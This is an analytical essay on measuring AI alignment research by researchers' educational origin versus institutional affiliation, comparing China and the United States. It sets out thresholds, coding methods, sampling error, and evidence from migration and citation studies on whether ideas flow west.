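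There is also some evidence that relations did not break down completely. The programme for NeurIPS 2026, held in Sydney with smaller sites in Paris and Atlanta, includes an invited talk by Liu Tieyan, the founding head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first invited speaker in the main venue to hold a post at a mainland university or research institute, though a single invitation is weak evidence about thousands of submissions.

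Liu's distinction also depends on counting by employer. Zhou Lidong gave an invited talk in 2024 as head of Microsoft Research Asia, but NetEase leaves him out because a foreign company owns the lab.

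## Counting alignment research by researcher origin

Nobody appears to have published a count of alignment or AI safety authors by origin. The NeurIPS talent studies record where researchers took their first degrees, but they cover all of machine learning, and the counts limited to safety research are by institution. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* records the organisations behind each paper but not the authors' education. In the neighbouring field of AI bias research, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 authors in the United States and 241 in China, presumably by workplace.

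Writing about the safety workforce doesn't fill the gap. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of everything its author could find on the subject in April 2026, reports many gaps in the published material and says the only sources available are often outdated or unreliable.

Even without a count by researcher origin, one can calculate how much American safety research China-educated authors would have to write for China to lead.

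### The share at which China overtakes the United States

ETO credits American institutions with 11,829 AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024 and Chinese institutions with 6,772. Suppose that China-educated authors earned a share *s* of the credit for the American papers, and move that credit to China:

China = 6,772 + 11,829*s*

United States = 11,829 − 11,829*s*

The two are equal when

*s* = (11,829 − 6,772) / (2 × 11,829) = 21.4 per cent.

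| Share of American credit moved | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,772 | 11,829 |
| 15% | 8,546 | 10,055 |
| 21.4% | about 9,300 | about 9,300 |
| 35% | 10,912 | 7,689 |

The threshold is low because moving one paper from the United States to China narrows the gap by two, so moving about 2,530 papers closes the gap of 5,057. The 15 and 35 per cent rows use the two most commonly quoted figures for the Chinese share of American AI talent, one for GPT-5's contributors and one for NeurIPS authors at American institutions. The United States leads in the 15 per cent row, and China leads in the 35 per cent row.

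The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two totals. If *r* is the number of American papers for each Chinese one, the threshold is (1 − 1/*r*)/2. An error that inflates both totals by the same proportion, such as a classifier tagging too many papers as safety research, doesn't change the threshold. The highly cited papers have nearly the same ratio as the rest, 1,643 American to 916 Chinese, which gives a threshold of 22 per cent.

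However, nobody knows the ratio of American to Chinese papers for alignment research alone, and it can be quite different in fields narrower than the one ETO counts. In AI bias research, *Whose fairness?* counts 389 papers with American authors and 60 with Chinese ones, a ratio of 6.5, so China would pull ahead only if more than about 42 per cent of the American credit moved to it. Moving 35 per cent would leave the United States ahead by 253 papers to 196. In general, moving 35 per cent puts China ahead only where the United States has fewer than about 3.3 times as many papers, and moving 15 per cent does so only where it has fewer than about 1.4 times as many.

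### What the estimate assumes

The calculation ignores joint papers, which ETO counts once for each country. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and has kept that position, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

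If *J* papers have authors in both countries and each country gets half the credit, the gap stays at 5,057 but the American total falls to 11,829 − *J*/2. With 2,000 joint papers, the threshold rises from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. If most American papers have no foreign co-author, *J* is below about 5,900 and the threshold stays under 29 per cent. Joint papers may also raise *s*, because the American side of a US–China team probably includes more China-educated people than other American teams.

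An analyst could replace the guess about *J* with data from ETO, which publishes counts of joint papers by pair of countries and includes AI safety as a field. The dataset omits any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, which should matter little for the United States and China. The joint papers and the national totals would have to come from the same edition of the database, because ETO's 2025 overhaul changed the American figures so much.

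Another assumption is that everyone working in China is China-educated. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's sample of NeurIPS 2025 authors, 57 per cent were China-educated and 69 per cent of those worked in China, so China-educated authors working in China made up 39.3 per cent of the sample. But 41 per cent of the sample worked in China, so roughly 4 per cent of the people working there had first degrees from elsewhere (1 to 7 per cent, allowing for rounding in the published figures). If safety research is similar, generously giving all of those people's credit to the United States raises the threshold to 23.7 per cent.

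The estimate also treats *s* as a share of credit, but the talent studies measure shares of people. These shares differ if China-educated researchers write more papers than their colleagues or work in larger teams.

The calculation's most important assumption is that the United States keeps all the credit not assigned to China-educated authors, including credit for work by graduates of Indian, German and Iranian universities. A full origin count would assign that credit to India, Germany and Iran.

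According to The Economist, roughly 35 per cent of NeurIPS 2025 authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and roughly 35 per cent had an American one. If the same were true of safety research, American graduates at American institutions would have credit for about 4,140 papers. Chinese institutions have credit for 6,772, not counting the work of Chinese researchers abroad.

On a full origin count, the United States could stay ahead only if its own graduates' share of the credit for papers from American institutions exceeded the share earned by China-educated authors by more than 57 percentage points. American graduates working abroad would help a little, but China-educated researchers in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere would help China too. The 21 per cent threshold is therefore a demanding test for China, because it requires China-educated researchers in the two countries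 to produce more than everyone else at American institutions combined.

### Why 35 and 15 per cent don't carry over to alignment

The 35 per cent figure is uncertain even for NeurIPS. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with a sample of more than 10,000, reports that the China-educated share of researchers in the United States rose by 4 percentage points after 2022. KrASIA gives the 2022 share as 38 per cent, so the current share would be about 42 per cent. This estimate is rough because Carnegie's 2022 figures differ slightly from those MacroPolo published at the time. Carnegie reports that 46 per cent of that year's authors worked in the United States, while MacroPolo reported 42 per cent.

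Counts of NeurIPS papers may also overstate the Chinese share of American research, since they miss the closed laboratories discussed earlier. The Economist adds that Chinese academics often need top conference papers for promotion, but this pressure should matter more for researchers who are in China or hope to return than for those settled at American companies.

Some alignment researchers probably resemble other machine-learning researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder for only about 600 of some 2,300 conference papers. In 2026 it was 150 of 954. Most people who write safety papers for the big conferences therefore seem to be ordinary machine-learning researchers who have taken up a safety topic, and 35 per cent is a reasonable first guess for those at American institutions.

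It is a worse guess for the dedicated safety organisations, which recruit differently and publish much of their work elsewhere. The same analysis found only nine conference papers on control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Both are active topics in reports, preprints and forum posts. The people who write those could have a much smaller China-educated share than NeurIPS authors do, but nobody has checked.

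The 15 per cent figure represents about 72 of 483 contributors to GPT-5, who, The Economist notes, include marketing, design and leadership staff. If a third of the contributors did no research and none of that third had studied in China, the share among the researchers would be 22 per cent, just enough to cross the threshold. But the figure counts Chinese degrees at any level, so the China-educated share may be lower.

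One laboratory's figures do not represent the others either. When Meta set up its "superintelligence lab" in 2025, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked staff list. That list uses a different test of origin from the earlier counts, and neither it nor the GPT-5 list separates alignment researchers from other staff. The figures for American institutions and companies range from 15 to 50 per cent, and the threshold falls within that range.

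### Five author lists coded both ways

Coding real papers shows why an origin count takes so much more work. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from Peking University, is about training a language model on human feedback to be helpful without being harmful. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment* (2023), from Carnegie Mellon and IBM, replaces most of that feedback with a short list of written principles. The study by Bucknall and colleagues has 22 authors at universities and research organisations such as Oxford, Stanford, RAND and Mila. The other two rows in the table are author lists for famous models, not alignment papers, and are included because journalists have looked into the contributors' education.

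| Author list | Credit to China by affiliation | Credit to China by origin |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | 1 | Unknown |
| *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment* | 0 | Unknown |
| Bucknall and colleagues | 0 | Unknown |
| GPT-5, all contributors | 0 | At most 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, core contributors | 1 | 1 |

These are illustrations, not a sample, and they can't support any estimate of China's share.

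The three safety papers list their authors' employers but not their first degrees, so researcher origin is marked "unknown". Many of the authors probably give their degrees on their own websites, but someone has to find and read each one. A 1 in the *Safe RLHF* row may well be right, since most people at Peking University studied in China, but entering it on that basis would present the assumption about people working in China as a finding.

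The contributor list for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, is the only one here with a firm origin score. According to The Economist, none of the model's core contributors held a degree from outside China. A Hoover Institution study found that, of the 31 people who appear on all seven of DeepSeek's papers, only ten have spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Both findings can be true, since someone can take every degree in China and still work abroad for a year, and The Economist's core contributors may not be the same people as Hoover's 31. But a count by career would give a lower Chinese share than a count by degree for much the same team.

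### How to do a proper count

The best starting point for choosing papers is the public list behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It contains 2,328 safety papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences, and each entry links to the paper's page on OpenReview, where many authors list their degrees. A narrow definition of alignment might include alignment training (457 papers), scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check; 164), scheming and deception (34), control (9) and model organisms (5), for a total of 669. Adding interpretability raises the total to 1,326. An analyst should choose the definition before looking at any authors and report results for both definitions if the choice is close.

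Three quarters of the 2,328 papers date from 2025 and 2026, so a count based on the whole list would mostly describe those two years. It would also leave out work not published at the conferences, including workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which the list's compilers say are a large part of safety work. A proper count would need separate lists of preprints, laboratory reports and posts on the main alignment forums, and a rule for counting work only once if it appears in more than one place.

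Analysts should also report a separate result for each kind of publication, because a pooled result depends on how many of each they happened to collect. Suppose the China-educated share of authors were 35 per cent for conference papers and 10 per cent for forum posts. Pooling equal numbers of papers and posts would give 22.5 per cent, while pooling three posts for every paper would give about 16 per cent.

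The database behind *The State of AI Safety in China* could supply Chinese preprints that did not appear at the conferences. But adding them would inflate China's share unless the analyst searched just as hard for American preprints.

Whoever decides whether a paper is about alignment should see only its title and abstract, so that a familiar name or famous laboratory doesn't influence the decision. The LessWrong classifier already works this way. It also scores how central safety is to each paper on a seven-point scale, so an analyst could check whether China's share changes as the cut-off gets stricter. A second reader should check a few hundred of the decisions, especially those near the boundary with fairness and hallucination research, where the classifier's makers admit that the categories blur.

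To find an author's first degree, the coder checks the author's OpenReview profile, then a personal website or CV, then an employer's biography. The coder records the source and the date for each author, and enters "unknown" if none of these sources gives a first degree. For the reasons given earlier, the coder should not use names to fill gaps.

Some cases need a rule before counting begins. New York University's Shanghai campus, for example, awards American degrees. Its graduates count as China-educated under the definition used here because the campus is in mainland China, but another analyst could reasonably decide otherwise.

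Software can do much of the searching. Ma and Yang at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace used AI tools to cover about 40 per cent of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, or 10,280 people according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The main risk is attaching the wrong biography to a name, especially in this count, because many Chinese researchers' names are spelled the same in Latin letters. A program looking for one Wei Zhang may find another. A person should check a random sample of a few hundred matches.

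Each paper should count as one unit, split equally among its authors. Whole counting, which credits a paper in full to every origin represented among its authors, works badly when teams are large. If 35 per cent of authors at American institutions were China-educated and teams of six formed at random, 92 per cent of papers would have at least one China-educated author and would count in full for China. If only 15 per cent were China-educated, 62 per cent of papers would still count in full for China. Splitting the credit also keeps a laboratory report with several hundred contributors from outweighing everything else in the sample.

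The analyst should publish the totals for all four groups in the table of researchers at the beginning, and add a fifth row for researchers whose degrees are unknown. Readers can then calculate the affiliation count, the origin count and the gap between them from the same set of papers. No published source lets them do this for alignment research. A public file that labels each researcher by origin would add little to these totals and could do harm.

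### How far off could the result be?

Suppose the count covers 1,000 authors at American institutions and finds that 35 per cent are China-educated. If the authors were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) = 3.0 percentage points.

But an analyst who samples papers gets authors in groups, and co-authors tend to resemble each other. For example, a professor from Nanjing may recruit several students from Nanjing. The usual correction multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of authors per paper and ρ measures how alike co-authors are. If ρ is 0, co-authors are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1, every team has either only China-educated members or none.

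The Economist's sample had about 6.5 authors per paper. With that figure and a ρ of 0.2, the correction is √2.1, or 1.45, and the margin grows to 4.3 points. The 1,000 authors then give the same precision as 476 unrelated ones. The 0.2 is only a guess, and a ρ of 0.5 would give a margin of 5.7 points. The analyst could use data from the count to see which value is closer.

An analyst can bring the margin back to 3.0 points with the same number of searches by looking up one randomly chosen author from each of 1,000 papers, instead of every author on 154 papers. The result still estimates the fractional count correctly, because the probability that an author chosen at random from a paper is China-educated equals the China-educated share of its authors. However, the analyst can't use this sample to find out how the result would change under first-author or last-author counting.

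Missing degree data are a bigger problem than sampling error. Suppose the analyst can find first degrees for only 800 of the 1,000 authors, and 280 of those 800 (35 per cent) are China-educated. If none of the other 200 are China-educated, the true share in the sample is 28 per cent, and if all of them are, it is 48 per cent. This 20-point range would be just as wide with 10,000 authors if a fifth of the degrees were still missing. Adding sampling error, with authors grouped by paper as before, widens it to about 24 to 52 per cent.

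Gaps of this size are realistic. The Hoover Institution study had affiliation data for 271 of DeepSeek's 356 authors, or 76 per cent. Of these, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The true share among all 356 could be from 41 to 65 per cent, depending on the 85 authors without data.

The extremes are unlikely, since the missing people would all have to be alike. But the missing people may differ from those with known degrees, because someone who works at a secretive company or has just started a doctorate may have no public CV.

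Whether the missing origins matter depends on the question. If a fifth of authors have unknown origins and 35 per cent of the rest are of Chinese origin, the Chinese share of all authors is at least 28 per cent, which is above the 21 per cent at which China overtakes the United States in ETO's totals. If only 15 per cent of the rest are of Chinese origin, the share is between 12 and 32 per cent, so China could rank above or below the United States.

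In that second case, the remaining time would be better spent on the missing degrees than on more authors. A researcher could pick 50 of the 200 missing people at random and find out where they studied by any legitimate means, including writing to ask. If all 50 answered and about a third were China-educated, the uncertainty that the missing degrees add to the overall figure would shrink from 10 points either way to less than 3.

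## Whether the counts show ideas moving west

People often treat the number of Chinese researchers in Western laboratories as evidence that ideas flow from China to the West. For alignment research, the full argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many authors of Western alignment papers are China-educated.
2. What these authors contribute to the papers comes from their education in China.
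3. Alignment ideas therefore flow from China to the West.

It is plausible that many authors were educated in China, because a negligible share would make alignment teams very unlike other machine-learning teams at American institutions. A good count by researcher origin would settle whether they were. It couldn't test the claim about what they learned there, because it records only where each researcher took a first degree.

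Even if the claim about education were true, it wouldn't quite show that alignment ideas are moving west. A student in Hefei who learns probability theory will use it in every paper she writes, but most of the theory came from Europe. Her university has given her an ability, but she would carry an alignment idea west only if she brought a particular method or result that began in China.

### What researchers learn after they leave

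Until recently, Chinese undergraduates had few chances to learn alignment from people working on it in China. Concordia AI counted only about seven papers a month on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions in 2023. Someone who graduated in 2018 and left for a doctorate in California probably first encountered alignment there, although she may have studied related topics such as robustness in China. The claim about education is more plausible for recent graduates, who could have worked with an established group at Peking University or the Shanghai AI Laboratory before they left.

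Publication records also suggest that emigrants do most of their research after leaving. In their 2023 study of the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics, Xie and Freeman looked up the earlier papers of diaspora researchers in the United States, whom they identified by name. These researchers had listed a Chinese address on only 12.4 per cent of their papers from before 2018, including papers on which they also listed an American address. Publication records don't cover coursework or unpublished ideas, but they are a reasonable guide to where people have done research.

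The host country can shape a paper in several ways. The San Francisco paper on training language models to admit uncertainty has China-educated authors. One of them might have learned from her doctoral supervisor in Pittsburgh how to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A colleague from India might have suggested the training signal, and the laboratory might have supplied an unreleased model and the computers to train it. None of this help would reduce China's credit in an origin count.

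Citation averages can't separate the effects of education and workplace. Xie and Freeman (2020) compared three groups of papers published in 2015, using the citations each paper received over the next three years.

| Papers from 2015 | Mean citations | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign addresses only, with a diaspora author | 18.3 | 8 |
| Chinese addresses only | 9.1 | 5 |
| Foreign addresses only, no diaspora author | 8.5 | 5 |

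Diaspora papers averaged twice as many citations as papers from China, and also twice as many as other foreign papers. Diaspora researchers and researchers in China mostly had a similar early education but worked in different places, so the first gap could come from the workplace, and the second could come from education. Both gaps could also come from selection, because foreign universities and employers choose whom to admit and hire, so emigrants aren't typical Chinese graduates. The medians are much closer than the means, so a small number of very highly cited papers account for much of the difference in means.

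### Skills and contacts that travel

The best reply is that people take their education with them when they emigrate. A rigorous training in mathematics can affect which problems a researcher attempts and how she tries to solve them. She also reads papers by her former classmates and teachers, and may hear about their work before they publish it. Xie and Freeman call this the "ethnic network" view of migration, in which emigrants connect their old and new countries. It contrasts with the "brain drain" view, which treats a scientist's departure as a loss to the country she leaves.

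There is good evidence that professional contacts survive a move. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2023), AlShebli, Memon and colleagues analysed more than 350,000 AI scientists who published between 2000 and 2021. They identified those who had published in China and later in the U.S., or the reverse. They compared each group of movers with scientists in the same country who had not made that move but had similar career lengths, output and citations.

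| Scientists | Collaboration rate with the other country | Rate for similar scientists who had not moved |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from China to the United States | 42% | 1.5% |
| Moved from the United States to China | 54% | 2.8% |

Some of this collaboration could come from people finishing old projects, but that can't explain why it continues for so long. Among scientists who moved to the United States, the rate of collaboration with China was 45 per cent just after the move and had risen to 51 per cent a decade later. Among those who moved to China, the rate of collaboration with the United States fell from 57 to 36 per cent.

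However, AlShebli and colleagues left out anyone who emigrated before publishing a paper. That group probably includes many China-educated alignment researchers, since most foreign researchers in the United States first arrived for graduate school. The movers in the study had already done research in China, so they had more colleagues to stay in touch with and more ideas of their own to take with them. A new graduate may have much weaker contacts, but a count by first degree treats her the same as someone who ran a laboratory in Beijing for ten years.

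Emigrants and returnees also take part in most joint work. Xie and Freeman found that 78.5 per cent of 2018 papers with both American and Chinese addresses had at least one diaspora or returnee author. If teams had drawn their American and Chinese members at random, the figure would have been about 51 per cent.

So the reply is right about contacts, but they let ideas travel in both directions, and a joint paper doesn't record who taught whom. If a researcher in California writes a paper with her former supervisor in Beijing, she may have learned a method from him or shown him one of hers.

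### Returnees and the eastward flow

The argument that education carries Chinese ideas west would also apply to people who moved the other way. If a degree from Tsinghua makes a method invented in San Francisco partly Chinese, then Yang Zhilin's doctorate from Carnegie Mellon makes his Kimi models partly American. Few people who make the argument draw the second conclusion.

Many researchers have moved from the United States to China. To find these returnees, Xie and Freeman sampled papers from 2018 with a Chinese address and searched their authors' earlier publications for an American address. They estimated that 38 per cent of the papers had at least one returnee author. Diaspora researchers appeared on 27 per cent of papers with an American address. In each country, only about 12 per cent of papers had addresses in both, so counting shared addresses, the usual measure of collaboration,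 misses most of the work by people with experience of both countries.

The 38 per cent figure leaves out people who studied in the United States but published nothing there, so the true share of Chinese papers with an American-trained author could be higher. But it also includes people as returnees if they wrote a single paper during a short visit.

The figures of 38 and 27 per cent show substantial movement both ways, but they also don't show whether China or America gains more ideas from the other. Both come from whole counting, which needs only one qualifying author per paper. When Xie and Freeman counted authors instead, giving more weight to those with more papers and less to those in large teams, the order reversed, with diaspora researchers making up 12 per cent of American authorship and returnees 8.5 per cent of Chinese authorship.

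#### DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek is a more recent example. The Hoover Institution (2026) study found that 53.5 per cent of the company's authors with known careers had spent them entirely at Chinese institutions. Another 30 per cent, or 80 people, had held an American affiliation, and they were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Of all the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China.

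Everyone in the sample behind the 70.3 per cent figure had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so one would expect most of them to be in China. The figure therefore isn't a rate of return for Chinese researchers in general. Sheehan and Zhuang had the opposite problem, because they started with researchers at American institutions and found that 87 per cent had stayed there. In the Hoover study, time spent in the United States didn't predict whether people returned, but only 13 authors had spent five years or more there.

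It is also unclear how much these researchers learned in America. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, an earlier edition covering DeepSeek's first five papers, found that 24 per cent of contributors had American ties, and that 63 per cent of those had spent only one year in the country. A year can change how someone works, but it is much shorter than a doctorate. Even so, Zegart and Johnston describe such returns as "a key mechanism for strategic knowledge transfer". If they are right, researchers who move from China to the United States could transfer knowledge in the same way.

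Counts of people also can't measure ideas that spread through open publication without anyone moving. Researchers who never left China build on the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and those in China could learn it by reading the paper.

#### Do more people move west than east?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China in 2025 and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. These figures could be used to argue that, although ideas travel both ways, the balance favours the West because more researchers leave China than go there. However, they appear to show the difference between where the NeurIPS authors in its sample were educated and where they work, not movements during one year. China's net loss equals 17 per cent of the sample of about 10,280 authors,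 which is very close to the gap between the 57 per cent educated in China and the 41 per cent working there.

The net loss therefore restates the gap between the origin and affiliation counts, and is not separate evidence of how ideas move. The net movement of people also need not match the net movement of ideas. A student who leaves Beijing at 22 with a first degree and returns at 30 with a doctorate and two years' experience at a company brings back to China far more knowledge of current research than she took away. She adds nothing to China's net loss, because she took her first degree in China and works there now.

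### Citations between China and the United States

Citations are more direct evidence, because they connect one piece of work to another. If an American paper uses a method from a Chinese paper and cites it, the idea has moved west, and the reverse case shows an idea moving east.

Xie and Freeman (2023) examined how papers from 2016 to 2018 cited papers from 2015. For the US and China, they used only papers with no foreign addresses, so that joint papers couldn't affect the results. American papers with a diaspora author cited Chinese papers 26,546 times and papers from the rest of the world 145,823 times, a ratio of 0.18. For American papers without a diaspora author, the counts were 27,647 and 263,932, a ratio of 0.10. Xie and Freeman report that the diaspora papers favoured Chinese work 1.8 times as much as the others did, but dividing the unrounded ratios gives 1.7.

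Xie and Freeman made the same kind of comparison for returnees and for citations in the other direction.

| Papers giving the citations | Papers they favour | Preference | Direction of any idea flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, with a diaspora author | Chinese | 1.7 | West |
| American | Chinese, with a returnee author | 2.0 | West |
| Chinese | American, with a diaspora author | 2.0 | East |
| Chinese, with a returnee author | American | 1.7 | East |

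These results support the reply about contacts, because papers by people who have moved are more closely connected to research in the other country. They also match the symmetry test almost perfectly, with the same two values in each direction.

The 2020 study found that diaspora papers favored Chinese work more strongly than Chinese papers favored diaspora work, but this doesn't settle whether ideas moved west. Xie and Freeman compared Chinese papers with those from all other countries, not only the United States. Diaspora papers cited the average Chinese paper 0.6 times and the average foreign paper without a diaspora author 0.7 times, a ratio of 0.86. Foreign papers without diaspora authors cited the same two groups 2.1 and 6.4 times, a ratio of 0.33. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a diaspora preference for Chinese work of 2.6. Chinese papers' preference for diaspora work,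 after a similar adjustment, was 1.56.

The 2020 study suggests that diaspora researchers carry more ideas out of China than into it. The American figures from 2023, 1.7 and 2.0, point slightly the other way. The two studies cover different countries and use different comparison groups, so they don't contradict each other, but together they don't clearly show which direction is stronger.

#### How much difference does the diaspora make?

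The preference of 1.7 accounts for about a fifth of the citations that American papers in the comparison gave to Chinese papers, so it doesn't mean that most Chinese ideas reach America through the diaspora. If American papers with diaspora authors had divided their citations between China and the rest of the world as other American papers did, they would have cited Chinese papers about 15,300 times instead of 26,546. The total from all the American papers in the comparison would have fallen from about 54,200 to 42,900. The 2020 study gives a similar estimate for all foreign countries, a fall of 21.5 per cent.

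The preference may also partly reflect what diaspora researchers study, since these comparisons don't adjust for field. If many emigrants work in materials science, where China publishes a great deal, their papers will cite more Chinese work than a typical American paper does, even if they have no contacts in China. Comparing papers within alignment would remove much of this problem, though its subfields could still differ.

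Some of the citations must be to the citing researchers' own earlier work. Xie and Freeman mention that diaspora researchers may cite papers they wrote in China. Analysts often remove self-citations because they can inflate a scientist's reputation, but here they can be useful evidence. If a researcher develops a method in Beijing, then moves to California and uses it there, the idea has moved west. The argument from education depends on moves like this, and a citation to her Beijing paper would help document it.

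### Citations that stay at home

A Chinese paper with many citations hasn't necessarily had much influence in the West. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) studied citations to 3.75 million articles in 461 leading English-language journals from 2000 to 2021. Chinese articles received 57.2 per cent of their citations from Chinese papers, while American articles received 37.1 per cent of theirs from American papers.

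A large country will naturally receive many citations from home, because it has many researchers who can cite its work. Qiu and colleagues adjust for this by subtracting the country's share of the world's papers:

home bias = share of citations from home − share of the world's papers.

China's home bias is 42.3 percentage points (57.2 − 14.9), the highest of any country, compared with 15.9 (37.1 − 21.2) for the United States. It was already 28.5 points for articles from 2000 and has grown steadily since. China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields in the study.

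In ETO's safety data, American papers average 48.1 citations and Chinese papers 35.5, a ratio of 1.4. If citations to AI safety papers follow the same pattern, 37 per cent of the American papers' citations and 57 per cent of the Chinese papers' come from their own country. Removing those leaves about 30 and 15 from abroad, a ratio of 2, so the American lead in foreign influence would be larger than the lead in total citations. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from journals across the sciences, and most machine-learning research appears at conferences.

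Home bias may arise because Chinese researchers cite each other unusually often or because foreign researchers cite them unusually rarely. A study of chemistry by the same economists, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, supports the second explanation for the United States. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* found that articles by Chinese scientists received 28 per cent fewer citations from American researchers than articles of similar quality by scientists from other countries. Only Chinese researchers with unusually deep networks in the United States could close part of this gap.

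The chemistry result suggests that contacts matter more than the education argument requires. Without them, American researchers may overlook useful Chinese work. But the contacts that helped belonged to the Chinese scientists who wrote the articles, who could have made them through a doctorate in America, a visit or a joint project. It is again unclear whether alignment is similar. Alignment researchers post much of their work online for free, which should make it easier to find, but they can still overlook papers by people they don't know.

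### What a citation does not prove

Authors cite papers for many reasons besides using their ideas, such as giving background, criticising a result or acknowledging a possible reviewer. Qiu and colleagues note that citations can serve "ceremonial, political, or strategic roles". They also found that, in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on the same topic as the cited paper.

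A Western citation to a Chinese paper doesn't prove that the idea began in China either. *Safe RLHF*, the Peking University paper on training a model to be helpful without being harmful, builds on learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017. If a British paper cites *Safe RLHF* only to explain what human feedback is, it has taken a Western idea from a Chinese source. If it adopts the Peking team's technique of training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, it has used something new from China. A citation database would record both cases the same way.

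Citation counts can miss ideas that moved west, because an engineer may read a Chinese paper and use its method in a product without publishing anything. They can also include citations where nothing was borrowed, as when two groups develop the same method independently and the later one cites the earlier one out of courtesy.

Joint papers are even harder to interpret. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reports that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 3 per cent, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12 per cent that Xie and Freeman found across the sciences, because WIRED divides by all the papers at the conference and they divided by the papers of one country. If a third of the NeurIPS papers had authors at American institutions, the 141 would be 8 per cent of those. The remaining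 difference could reflect the field or the date. Xie and Freeman found that the number of joint US–China papers fell by about a tenth between 2020 and 2022.

These 141 papers show that people in China and the United States still work together, but not whose ideas they used. An affiliation count that splits credit would divide each paper between the two countries even if every idea in it came from one of them. The figure of 141 also leaves out every paper on which a researcher in one country used work from the other without a co-author there.

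WIRED also looked at how researchers in each country use AI models from the other. This is closer to measuring the flow of ideas, since it concerns what people work with rather than where they work. For alignment, however, using a model is different from adopting an idea. A team in London might test its own alignment method on Alibaba's Qwen because anyone can download the model. The team's experiments may depend on Qwen, but the method is still British.

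### Evidence of a westward flow in alignment

To show that an alignment idea moved west, one would need to establish three things:

- A team at a Chinese institution was the first to develop the method, result or dataset.
- A Western institution later used it in its own work, for example to train or test a model.
- The Western team credited the Chinese one, or left other evidence of where it got the idea.

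This test uses the country where a method was developed, regardless of its authors' origins. A method that a Tsinghua graduate invents in Boston, for example, counts as developed in the United States.

Some cases meet the test. In 2023, researchers at Peking University released BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and model answers that people had labelled as safe or harmful. The following year, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it to help evaluate WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful requests and answers, and credited the Peking team in its paper.

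A single case shows that some ideas move west, but not how many. To measure this, an analyst could take a sample of Western alignment papers, list every outside method and dataset each team used, then trace each item to the paper that introduced it and record where its authors worked. When a method extends an older one, the analyst should credit only the part that the Western team adopted. Two people should code some of the same papers independently, because it will often be unclear whether a team used an idea or only mentioned it.

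The result would need a benchmark, as in the work on home bias. Suppose 500 Western papers used 2,000 methods and datasets from other teams, and 160 of these, or 8 per cent, came from Chinese institutions. If Chinese institutions had written 12 per cent of the earlier papers available to the Western researchers, those researchers would be using Chinese work a third less than its volume would suggest. If the share were 5 per cent, they would be using it more than expected. The benchmark must include only papers that came out before the Western ones, because China's output has grown quickly and counting later papers would overstate how much Chinese work was available to use.

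The analyst should code a sample of Chinese papers in the same way, to see how many Western methods and datasets they use. Without that comparison, a large westward flow of ideas could look like a Chinese lead even if the eastward flow were much larger.

Data on first degrees would help explain the results. If Western teams with China-educated members used more Chinese methods than similar teams without them, that would support the view that emigrants carry ideas or at least know where to find them. The teams compared should work on the same problem, to avoid the difficulty with fields in Xie and Freeman's figures. The comparison should also separate people who did research in China from those who left straight after a first degree. If only the first group used more Chinese methods, research experience in China would explain the difference better than undergraduate education.

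Brookings, an American think tank, analyzed more than two million AI papers to see how researchers in one city build on work from others. AlShebli and colleagues describe a related study of citations, joint papers and migration between cities, which found that Beijing did more to connect East and West than all other cities combined. Both studies cover AI in general and rely partly on citations, so they can't show which ideas alignment researchers used. There are few enough alignment papers that people could read a good sample to find out.

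Even a careful reading would miss methods that companies adopt without publishing, so published cases can show only the minimum flow of ideas in each direction.
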